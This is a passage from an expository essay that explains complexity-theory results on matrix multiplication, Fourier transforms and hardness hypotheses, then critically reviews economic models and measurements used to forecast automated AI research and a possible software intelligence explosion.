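The general bound exceeds n², the number of entries in the answer, only when n is above 16, and it exceeds Bläser's 2.5n² only when n is above 625. Knowing ω exactly therefore has almost no effect on the search for better small schemes.

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that no single scheme is best, because given any fixed scheme, one can construct another with a lower exponent. Suppose, for example, that the exponents of fixed schemes can get arbitrarily close to 9/4 but no lower. A scheme for 256 × 256 matrices with 262,144 products would have an exponent of exactly 9/4, because 256^(9/4) = 2¹⁸ = 262,144. One could then construct a scheme with an exponent below 9/4, which contradicts the supposition, so every scheme of this size needs at least one more product.

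A single program can still achieve the exponent, in the sense that defines ω, by switching to better schemes as the matrices grow, so that the margin above 9/4 shrinks towards zero. These endless improvements are much smaller than those in Blum's speed-up theorem, where each new program is exponentially faster than the last. All the possible improvements in the matrix multiplication exponent, from Strassen's scheme onwards, add up to less than 0.56.

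### How the Fourier transform escaped an older bound

The Fourier transform shows why the exact model of computation matters. For decades, the best evidence that the transform needs about n log n operations was a theorem Jacques Morgenstern published in 1973. Each operation forms a weighted sum of two values, and Morgenstern assumed that no weight is larger than 1 in absolute value.

The proof is short. Every value calculated along the way is a weighted sum of the n inputs, so one can represent it by its list of n weights. Choose any n of these lists and take the volume of the n-dimensional box they span. At the start, the only lists are those of the inputs, and the largest volume is 1. A new operation with small weights can at most double it. The n outputs of the Fourier transform span a box of volume n^(n/2). So there must be at least

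log₂(n^(n/2)) = (n/2) log₂ n

operations, which matches the growth of the fast Fourier transform.

OpenAI's November algorithm takes about n times the square root of log n operations. This doesn't contradict Morgenstern's theorem, because the algorithm may use larger weights than the theorem allows. If all weights stayed below some fixed size, each operation could increase the volume only by a fixed factor, and the number of operations would again have to grow like n log n. Any circuit whose operation count grows as slowly as OpenAI's must therefore use larger and larger weights as n increases. Large weights can magnify rounding errors, so an algorithm that saves operations in this model may be less accurate on a real computer.

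The upper bound starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that only adds and subtracts. Maier describes how OpenAI's algorithm processes many inputs together, with suitably shifted signs. A polynomial of fairly low degree then gives nearly every result exactly, and the algorithm corrects the few exceptions separately. The square root in the bound comes from the polynomial's degree, which grows only like √k for a transform with k stages.

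The matching lower bound holds for weights of any size. According to Maier, theorists had tried since the 1970s to find an explicit calculation of this type that provably requires a number of operations growing faster than n. OpenAI's proof shows that a circuit that is too small would split the Fourier matrix into a part with few independent rows and a part with few nonzero entries, and that no such split exists. The bound holds even if the circuit's output is wrong in certain limited ways. Lean has checked the proofs of both the upper and lower bounds.

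For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Replacing log₂ n with its square root would therefore make the transform at most four or five times as fast, ignoring constant factors.

### Where galactic algorithms come from

Pass calls the new matrix method galactic because its hidden constants are "enormous". If its constant factor were a trillion times that of Strassen's method, it would be faster only for matrices with more than 10²¹ rows.

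A matrix multiplication method with a low exponent might still be fast in practice. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^(9/4) is about 170 times smaller than n^2.807. The known lower bounds don't rule out a method that achieves much of this gain, but nobody has found one. The value of ω gives little guidance about the constant factors.

Integer multiplication is a good example of how an algorithm becomes galactic. In a preprint dated September 23, 2026, OpenAI showed that two n-digit numbers can be multiplied in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Many theorists had believed that n log n was the best possible rate. Buterin (2026) explains the algorithm step by step in *What AI math is like*.

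Fast multiplication methods treat the digits of a number as a list. Multiplying 1234 by 5678 means multiplying every digit of the first number by every digit of the second and adding up the products that belong to the same power of ten. The sums are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns them into 7,006,652. Done directly, this takes 16 digit multiplications, or n² for n-digit numbers. The Fourier transform converts each list of digits into a new list, and only the matching entries of the two new lists have to be multiplied. Reversing the transform on those products gives the seven sums. The transforms take most of the computation, so a faster transform gives faster multiplication.

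The new algorithm uses lists whose length is a product of different primes. A list of 15 values, for example, fits into a 3 × 5 table, and transforming the rows and the columns transforms the whole list. With k different primes, the table has k dimensions. The algorithm carries out small steps in many dimensions at once instead of working through the dimensions one after another. Each group of simultaneous steps is a Walsh transform, and OpenAI found a way to do a large batch of these with slightly less work than doing them separately.

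The saving appears only when k is large and the batch contains very many transforms. But each prime can be used only once, so the table grows extremely fast. Ten primes already require a table of at least 6.5 billion values, and a hundred require more than 10²¹⁹. No computer could store that many, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Other algorithms are galactic because the improvement itself is tiny. OpenAI's first Fourier algorithm, which Cook wrote about in October, saves a factor of (log n)^ε with ε = 10⁻¹³. To halve the number of steps, log n would have to be 2 to the power of ten trillion. But the November algorithm made the October one obsolete within seven weeks, so a tiny first improvement doesn't mean later ones will be tiny too. Buterin notes that most but not all of the recent AI discoveries appear to be galactic.

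### Hypotheses that fell in October

The hope that ω is 2, which would have meant that better algorithms exist, turned out to be wrong. In October 2026, three prominent guesses that better algorithms don't exist also turned out to be wrong.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two of these conjectures, with a proof that came from an Anthropic model. One was the 3SUM hypothesis. The other concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. For each pair, the standard method compares the best route found so far with a detour through each other point, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Theorists had assumed that no method could have an exponent lower than 3.

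| Problem | Assumed minimum | New algorithm | Input size at which the work is halved, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 10³⁷⁶ numbers |
| Shortest routes between all pairs | n³ | n^2.9995 | 10⁶⁰² points |

Users of navigation software won't notice a difference, but the effect on theory is much larger because many other results relied on these hypotheses. A typical result had the form "if this problem had a faster algorithm, so would shortest paths, and therefore it has none". The implication is still a theorem, but the conclusion that no faster algorithm exists no longer follows. For problems equivalent to shortest paths in this sense, the reverse implication now gives slightly faster algorithms.

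The exponential time hypothesis is a stronger assumption. It concerns formulas with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables, such as "x or y or not z". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2ⁿ steps, and the best earlier methods took about 1.31ⁿ. According to the hypothesis, the time must grow at least as fast as bⁿ for some fixed b greater than 1.

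Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported on October 27 that OpenAI's models had generated a proof that the hypothesis is false. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) calls the hypothesis a foundational assumption of computer science. Its failure means that for every b above 1, some algorithm takes fewer than bⁿ steps once n is large enough. This is a far bigger change in growth rate than the other two. For n = 1,000, 1.31ⁿ is about 10¹¹⁷, while 1.001ⁿ is less than 3. But the algorithm for b = 1.001 may become faster only when n is extremely large.

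Refuting the hypothesis also wouldn't show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A running time such as 2^√n grows more slowly than bⁿ for every b > 1 but faster than any fixed power of n. P could therefore still differ from NP.

### Machines that prove lower bounds

AI systems have refuted hypotheses by finding algorithms, and they have also proved that some algorithms don't exist. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It is about two quantities that look almost the same. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

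determinant = ad − bc and permanent = ad + bc.

The determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix are both sums of n! products, each with one entry from every row and column. In the determinant, half of the products have a minus sign, while in the permanent all have a plus sign. Because of the minus signs, subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant. One can use this to turn most entries into zeros and calculate the determinant in about n³ steps. The permanent doesn't have this property. The proofs show that, if one can only add and multiply, the number of operations needed to calculate the permanent over ordinary numbers grows faster than any fixed power of n.

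OpenAI's proof about ω also implies a lower bound for ordinary logical circuits. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir pointed this out in *New Scientist*, and Go Check Yourself confirmed the step in Lean. To check whether all the words in a suitable list of n bits are different, a circuit needs more than about n(log n)^η gates, where η is a positive number that the proof doesn't determine. This is only slightly more than n, but theorists had failed for decades to prove that a problem of this kind needs more than a fixed multiple of n gates.

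Neither result settles P versus NP, which was still open in early December 2026. VP ≠ VNP applies to programs that treat their inputs as indivisible numbers, and programs that work with individual bits have more options. The bound for logical circuits is far below the one P ≠ NP would require, which grows faster than every fixed power of n. Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", while Lance Fortnow sees no good approach to one.

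P ≠ NP is a safer guess than the exponential time hypothesis because it rules out only polynomial-time methods for NP-complete problems. It could still be true if a discovery disproved the hypothesis. But P ≠ NP is unproved, and the main evidence that no machine will find a polynomial-time method is still that people and machines have searched for one and failed.

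## What forecasts of automated AI research assume about limits

Most forecasts of AI progress use a few numbers, such as how much harder each software improvement is to find than the last and how much computing the search takes, rather than hardness theorems. These numbers matter most for forecasts of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of human AI developers. Some writers do argue from hardness. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems, and many tasks in AI contain such problems, so these writers conclude that AI systems can improve only slowly.

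### From hard problems to slow progress

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, writes out the argument from hardness in order to reject it. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
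4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small consequences in the long run.
6. Therefore AI systems, even all of them together, will have only small consequences.

Premise 1 wrongly equates a task with its most demanding version. A delivery company needs a short route through today's addresses, not a method that finds the shortest route through any list. By 2007 a computer had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one. People can also change the task. For example, warehouse owners put barcodes on the floor so that their robots don't have to be good at working out their location.

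Premise 3 depends on the growth rate. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a million times faster can handle an n only 20 larger. If it takes n³ steps, the same machine can handle an n 100 times as large. Premise 4 fails wherever a small advantage decides who wins. Gwern also notes that Nathan Myhrvold, who supports the argument, mentions chess and Go, which machines now play better than any human even though both games are computationally hard in the way that was supposed to stop machines.

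The argument needs all its premises, so one false premise defeats it, but that doesn't show that progress will be fast. The writer Ramez Naam gave a better version of the argument. He supposed that the difficulty of designing an AI system grows with the square of the intelligence one wants, and concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

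The 70 percent is √2 divided by 2, which assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can build only another system of intelligence 1, although the team in the example has just built one of intelligence 2. A later post by Naam uses a more consistent rule, in which a designer of intelligence 1 can build a system of intelligence 2. If difficulty still grows with the square of intelligence, a designer of intelligence N can build a system of intelligence 2√N. Successive systems then have intelligence 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, each improving on the last by a smaller amount as they approach 4.

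The limit of 4 also assumes that every generation has the same computers and the same amount of time, which is one of Gwern's objections. If giving a designer a hundred times the computing power helps as much as making it a hundred times as intelligent, the limit rises to 400. And if difficulty grows only in proportion to intelligence, each system can build one twice as intelligent as itself, and there is no limit. So the conclusion depends on an exponent that Naam chose as an illustration. Complexity theory doesn't supply that exponent, because nobody has defined "intelligence 2" precisely enough to prove anything about how hard it is to build.

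### Returns and the ceiling

More careful models include a similar exponent, which researchers have tried to estimate. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI systems that do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software lets those computers run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes progress faster and faster without new hardware.

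Their central parameter, r, measures the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose r is 1/2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes four times as much research as the one before, but the improved software does research only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

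2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The table shows how long ten and forty doublings take for three values of r:

| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | r | Ten doublings | Forty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 1.48 | 27 months | 30 months |
| The same | 1 | 60 months | 20 years |
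| 1.2 times | 0.79 | 156 months | 3,700 years |

A modest difference in returns changes the total time from two and a half years to longer than the recorded history of most countries. In the fast case, all the doublings together take less than 30 months, however many there are. That can't be right, because the fortieth would take about 44 minutes, and training and testing a large model takes weeks. If no doubling could take less than a month, the first ten would still take 27 months, but forty would take 57.

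The ceiling is the efficiency of the best possible software. It limits how far progress can go, and returns determine how fast progress is. If the ceiling is ten doublings away, software can become about a thousand times as efficient, and progress stops there even with excellent returns. If it is forty doublings away, software can become about a trillion times as efficient. The extra thirty doublings take three months in the fast case but more than 3,600 years in the slow one, so a high ceiling is of little use if returns are poor.

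In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) let r range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the toy case, each doubling would then take between 2.8 times (at the lowest r) and 0.6 times (at the highest) as long as the last. They placed the ceiling 6 to 16 years away at the recent rate of progress, and assumed that automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. They estimated a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in under a year, and a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

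Neither forecasting model includes uncomputability. The ceiling is a guess because trying every program up to a given size would take far too long, and nobody has a useful lower bound on the computing needed to train a capable model. The exact exponent of matrix multiplication wouldn't provide one, since the methods that approach it are faster only for matrices too large to occur in practice, and the computing needed for training depends on much more than the growth rate of one operation.

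### When experiments need computers

AI researchers rarely know that an idea works until they have trained a model with it. A million automated researchers could therefore end up waiting for a free computer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this in a model where A is the quality of algorithms, K the computing available for research and L the amount of research labour, human or automated. Quality improves at the rate

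dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ.

Here θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If labour were the only input, r would be λ/(1 − φ).

The function F combines computing and labour into research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

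The weight γ says how important computing is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, says how well labour can replace it. Suppose γ is 1/2, and K and L both start at 1, so that research effort is 1. If automation raises labour to 1,000 and computing stays the same, effort becomes:

| σ | Research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 266 |

With σ = 1/2, the formula simplifies to 2KL/(K + L), and no amount of labour can more than double the effort. Whitfill and Wu show that, on a fixed stock of computers, growth becomes explosive only under these conditions:

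- φ > 1, if σ is below 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, if σ is exactly 1
- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1

The last condition is the same as r > 1. The condition for σ below 1 is much harder to meet. If φ were above 1, even a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion, because each improvement would make the next proportional improvement easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek up to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing look like good substitutes.

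But the companies' largest AI models also grew, so an experiment near full size needed more and more computing. A second version of the model replaces K with the number of such experiments a company can run, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

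So the same 27 data points support both an explosion and a complete bottleneck. The second estimate is especially fragile because Whitfill and Wu assumed, from one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant throughout their data, so the data can't be used to estimate how companies react when that number changes. They concede that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

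Small experiments could ease the bottleneck. If results at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted results at full size, the same computers could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In the model, this raises the amount of research but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because the thousandfold gain happens only once.

Human labour can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks AI systems can do and tasks only people can do. In its model, a 1 percent advance in technology raises the research AI systems produce per unit of computing by η percent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ percent. Tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

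In the extreme case, where no task can replace another, research can speed up at most tenfold if a fixed number of people must still do a tenth of the tasks. Halving the human share doubles that cap, but making the AI systems cheaper doesn't raise it. The model leaves out the computing used for experiments and training, so it doesn't show whether the need for that computing would stop an explosion that the model otherwise allows.

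*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes more of these shortages in one model. Better algorithms affect later research directly, by making further improvements easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by making AI systems more capable researchers. A shortage of human labour, experiments, training runs or computing power to run the AI researchers can weaken the indirect effect. Capability also depends on data. These are all limits on particular resources. None of these economic models requires a company to have the best possible algorithm or a procedure that can judge every program.

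### A faster part and a slower whole

AlphaEvolve, which found the 48-product scheme for 4 × 4 matrices, has already improved the training of the models it runs on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system improved a kernel that multiplies large matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel cuts each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix and on details of the chip. The system rewrote the rule that chooses the size. Tile size doesn't change which products the kernel computes, so the system could search for faster rules without checking that each candidate was equivalent to the original.

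The researchers collected matrix sizes that occur in practice, used half of them for the search, and kept the other half to test the result. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had written. Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent.

These two figures reveal how much of the training time the kernel took. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81 percent, of its former time, so it saves 19 percent. If its share of the total was s, then

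0.19 × s = 0.01,

and s is about 5 percent. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have reduced the total by only 5 percent. To go further, someone has to improve the other 95 percent.

The value of a small gain depends on how often it is used. AlphaEvolve also wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, a great deal of hardware at Google's size. In the models above, though, this is a one-time increase of 0.7 percent in K, and r depends on how hard the next such gain is to find. The system also found a way to simplify a chip circuit, but Google's ordinary design tools would have caught this later anyway.

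The kernel work also saved time, which matters more for forecasts. AlphaEvolve did in days the tuning that used to take experts months. If this happened throughout AI research, the labour term L would rise sharply. However, AlphaEvolve needs an automatic way to score candidates, and Novikov and colleagues left out problems that require experiments by hand.

### Improvements that depend on scale

To estimate returns, forecasters need to know how quickly algorithms have improved. According to one widely used figure, better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a language model of given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that factor came from. They removed recent improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more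 computing it then needed.

Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. Multiplying their separate gains gives an expected factor of 21.7 over an older kind of network called an LSTM, but the measured factor for the combination was 7.9. Even with improvements that other researchers had measured, the total at small scale stayed below 100, far short of 22,000.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 at one level of accuracy and 29 at a stricter one. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a gain of 352 times, and a better rule for dividing a budget between larger models and more data multiplies that by another 3.7. Together these account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold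 gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. This is a long extrapolation, because the models they trained had at most 29 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of what a leading model has.

If this is right, some of the measured progress in algorithms came from buying computers. Budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold per year. If an invention's advantage over the old design doubles whenever the computing budget grows a hundredfold, that growth doubles the advantage roughly every three and a quarter years without further invention. A forecaster who compares each year's models with the old design will then see exponential progress, even though a comparison with the new design would show none.

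A forecast of progress on fixed hardware can therefore go wrong if it takes its returns from a period when hardware was growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the alternatives in terms of a line,

capability = k × log(training computing) + b.

An invention that raises b adds the same capability for any number of operations, while one that raises k adds more as the number of operations grows. With base-10 logarithms, raising k from 10 to 11 adds 20 points at 10²⁰ operations and 25 points at 10²⁵. Inventions that raise k make past progress look faster than it would have been on fixed hardware, but they also mean that companies with very large computers have more to gain from the next one.

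It also makes small experiments less reliable. A test at the lower accuracy level would have greatly underestimated the benefit of the Transformer. If many future improvements are like that, researchers can't replace most full-size experiments with small ones, and the pessimistic estimate of σ becomes more plausible.

### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

Labour can also replace computing if researchers choose their experiments better. Suppose one researcher needs ten experiments to find a useful improvement and another only four. In the economic models, the second researcher's better judgement has nearly the same effect as having 2.5 times as many computers for research. These gains have a limit, because learning the result of an experiment takes some minimum amount of computing, but nobody knows how far away that minimum is.

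Quick experiments make it easier to choose well, because researchers can use each result to correct a poor choice and pick the next experiment. When experiments are slow and expensive, researchers have to judge more ideas before testing them. In an essay cited in Chen and colleagues' survey, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, while people still set the direction of research. Chen and colleagues divide the work left to people into checking results, which better tests can help with, and deciding which questions are worth testing, for which there is usually no score to optimize.

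A faulty acceptance test can send automated research in the wrong direction, but an unreliable judge needn't stop it. Suppose half of all proposals are good and a judge is correct 60 percent of the time. Out of 100 proposals that it approves, about 60 are good, compared with 50 if they were chosen at random. If experiments are quick and need little computing, a lab can try all 100 and keep what works. If each takes a month on a large computer, the 40 bad proposals use up 40 months of computing time. Poor judgement therefore limits progress more when a lab can run fewer experiments.

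### Is research already speeding up?

Measuring a whole company directly avoids having to add up all these parts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic for eleven weeks and published its findings on November 5, 2026. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from an index that combines many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. The index gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterward.

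The estimate is sensitive to how one rates the difficulty of the tests. Under other assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed in October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It also judged that faster growth in the computing power used for training couldn't explain the change, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for that.

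In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) turned these figures into a forecast for the AI Futures Project. If progress is 1.9 times its historical rate and AI accounts for a guessed 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would raise progress to about 1.7 times that rate. Under the same guess, METR's wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 becomes 1.1 to 2.5.

Speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7 takes much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity, because part of the progress comes from buying more computers. If software normally provides half of the progress, it has to improve 2.4 times as fast. In the example with σ = 1/2, where extra labour could at most double research effort, no number of automated researchers could achieve that 2.4-fold speedup on the same computers. If METR's central figures were accurate, the bottleneck could not be that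 tight.

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Its main model combines coding labour with experimental computing to get the number of experiments, then multiplies that number by "research taste", the average value of the experiments that researchers choose. In an earlier update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe another key parameter, the effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) needed to automate coding. They had set this parameter from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

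The November update compares several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending reports by staff of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's tasks that are automated | Late 2027 |
| Main model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

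All the forecasters concluded that such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Extending a trend assumes that no limit will interrupt it before the predicted date. The main model includes scarce computing and diminishing returns, but its February date comes from an unusual set of runs. Less than three months earlier, even the most optimistic version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Keeping only runs that reach that speed-up is reasonable if the measurement is accurate, but it selects the wrong runs if the true speed-up is nearer 1.1. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

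Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against a limit close to the current pace, but weaker evidence against one at ten times that pace. With σ = 1/2, doubling labour raises research effort by a third, and doubling it again raises effort by a further fifth. Neither gain suggests a limit is near, although research effort can never exceed twice its starting level.

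Faster coding alone can have little effect on the pace of research. If writing code took 30 percent of a research project's time and now took none, the project would finish only about 1.4 times as fast. If most of the remaining time went into waiting for training runs, a company could write far more code and still release models at the old rate.

A company can also depend heavily on AI without making faster progress. When improvements get harder to find, it needs more and more research effort just to keep its models' scores rising at the same rate. AI can supply much of that effort without making the scores rise any faster, but progress would slow if the company stopped using it.

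How much AI speeds up research matters for safety policy as well as forecasting. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's study gives a central estimate of the speedup just below 2, with ranges that extend well to both sides. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

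### Growth that levels off

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat both an explosion and a fizzle as serious possibilities. Their team at Google DeepMind includes Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, whose theorems about universal search and prediction appeared earlier. They estimate that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year. Each year, hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies to 11.25 before rounding down.

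By these figures, if software reached its ceiling and algorithms stopped improving, growth in effective compute would slow to 3.75-fold per year. It would continue at that rate for as long as companies could keep increasing their spending and chips kept improving. Ability may not grow as fast. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, even tenfold growth per year yields only one step per year.

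Recursive self-improvement could make the growth rate rise. In theory, this can lead to hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date, as the doublings in the toy case do after 30 months. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because real systems usually run into obstacles long before that date. Growth then slows and levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. They consider it unknown at what point this will happen in AI research.

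Early data can't show how high the ceiling is. In a simple S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to progress toward the ceiling. At a level of 10, the rate is 1 percent below its starting value if the ceiling is 1,000, and a thousandth of a percent below if the ceiling is a million. No index of AI capability is precise enough to detect that difference.

*From AGI to ASI* discusses uncomputability but does not use it in its estimates of growth. The path it describes ends, in theory, at Universal AI, Hutter's definition of an agent that does as well as possible across all computable environments. No program can be that agent, because the definition relies on the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable. A real system could fall far short of Universal AI and still outperform every human organization, so the definition does not imply a date or level at which progress has to stop.

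Theorems can settle some disagreements about automated research. The claim that a program's Kolmogorov complexity prevents it from ever writing a better program is a mathematical mistake, and correcting it requires no measurements. But a proof that P ≠ NP would not change r or σ, since both describe how fast researchers actually find useful improvements, and researchers don't find them by solving every instance of an NP-complete problem exactly. A strong lower bound on the computation needed to train a model of a given ability would change forecasts, because it would replace the guessed ceiling in forecasting models with a proved one.

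Sometimes a theorem proves that a limit exists, but only measurement can give its value. A language model learns by predicting the next word or part of a word, and information theory proves that its average error can't fall below the entropy of the text, the part that nobody could predict. The theorem doesn't give the value of this entropy for English prose or computer code. Gundlach and colleagues needed a value to compare how quickly different designs approach the limit, so they used an estimate of 1.9 on the usual scale of error.

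The dispute about experiments is entirely about measurement, and better data than Whitfill and Wu's could settle much of it. A laboratory could give similar groups of AI researchers different amounts of computing for several months and compare what they discover. σ would be high if groups with a tenth of the computing found nearly as much, and low if they spent most of the time waiting. The laboratory would have to run the final tests at full size, because small tests would miss improvements like the Transformer.
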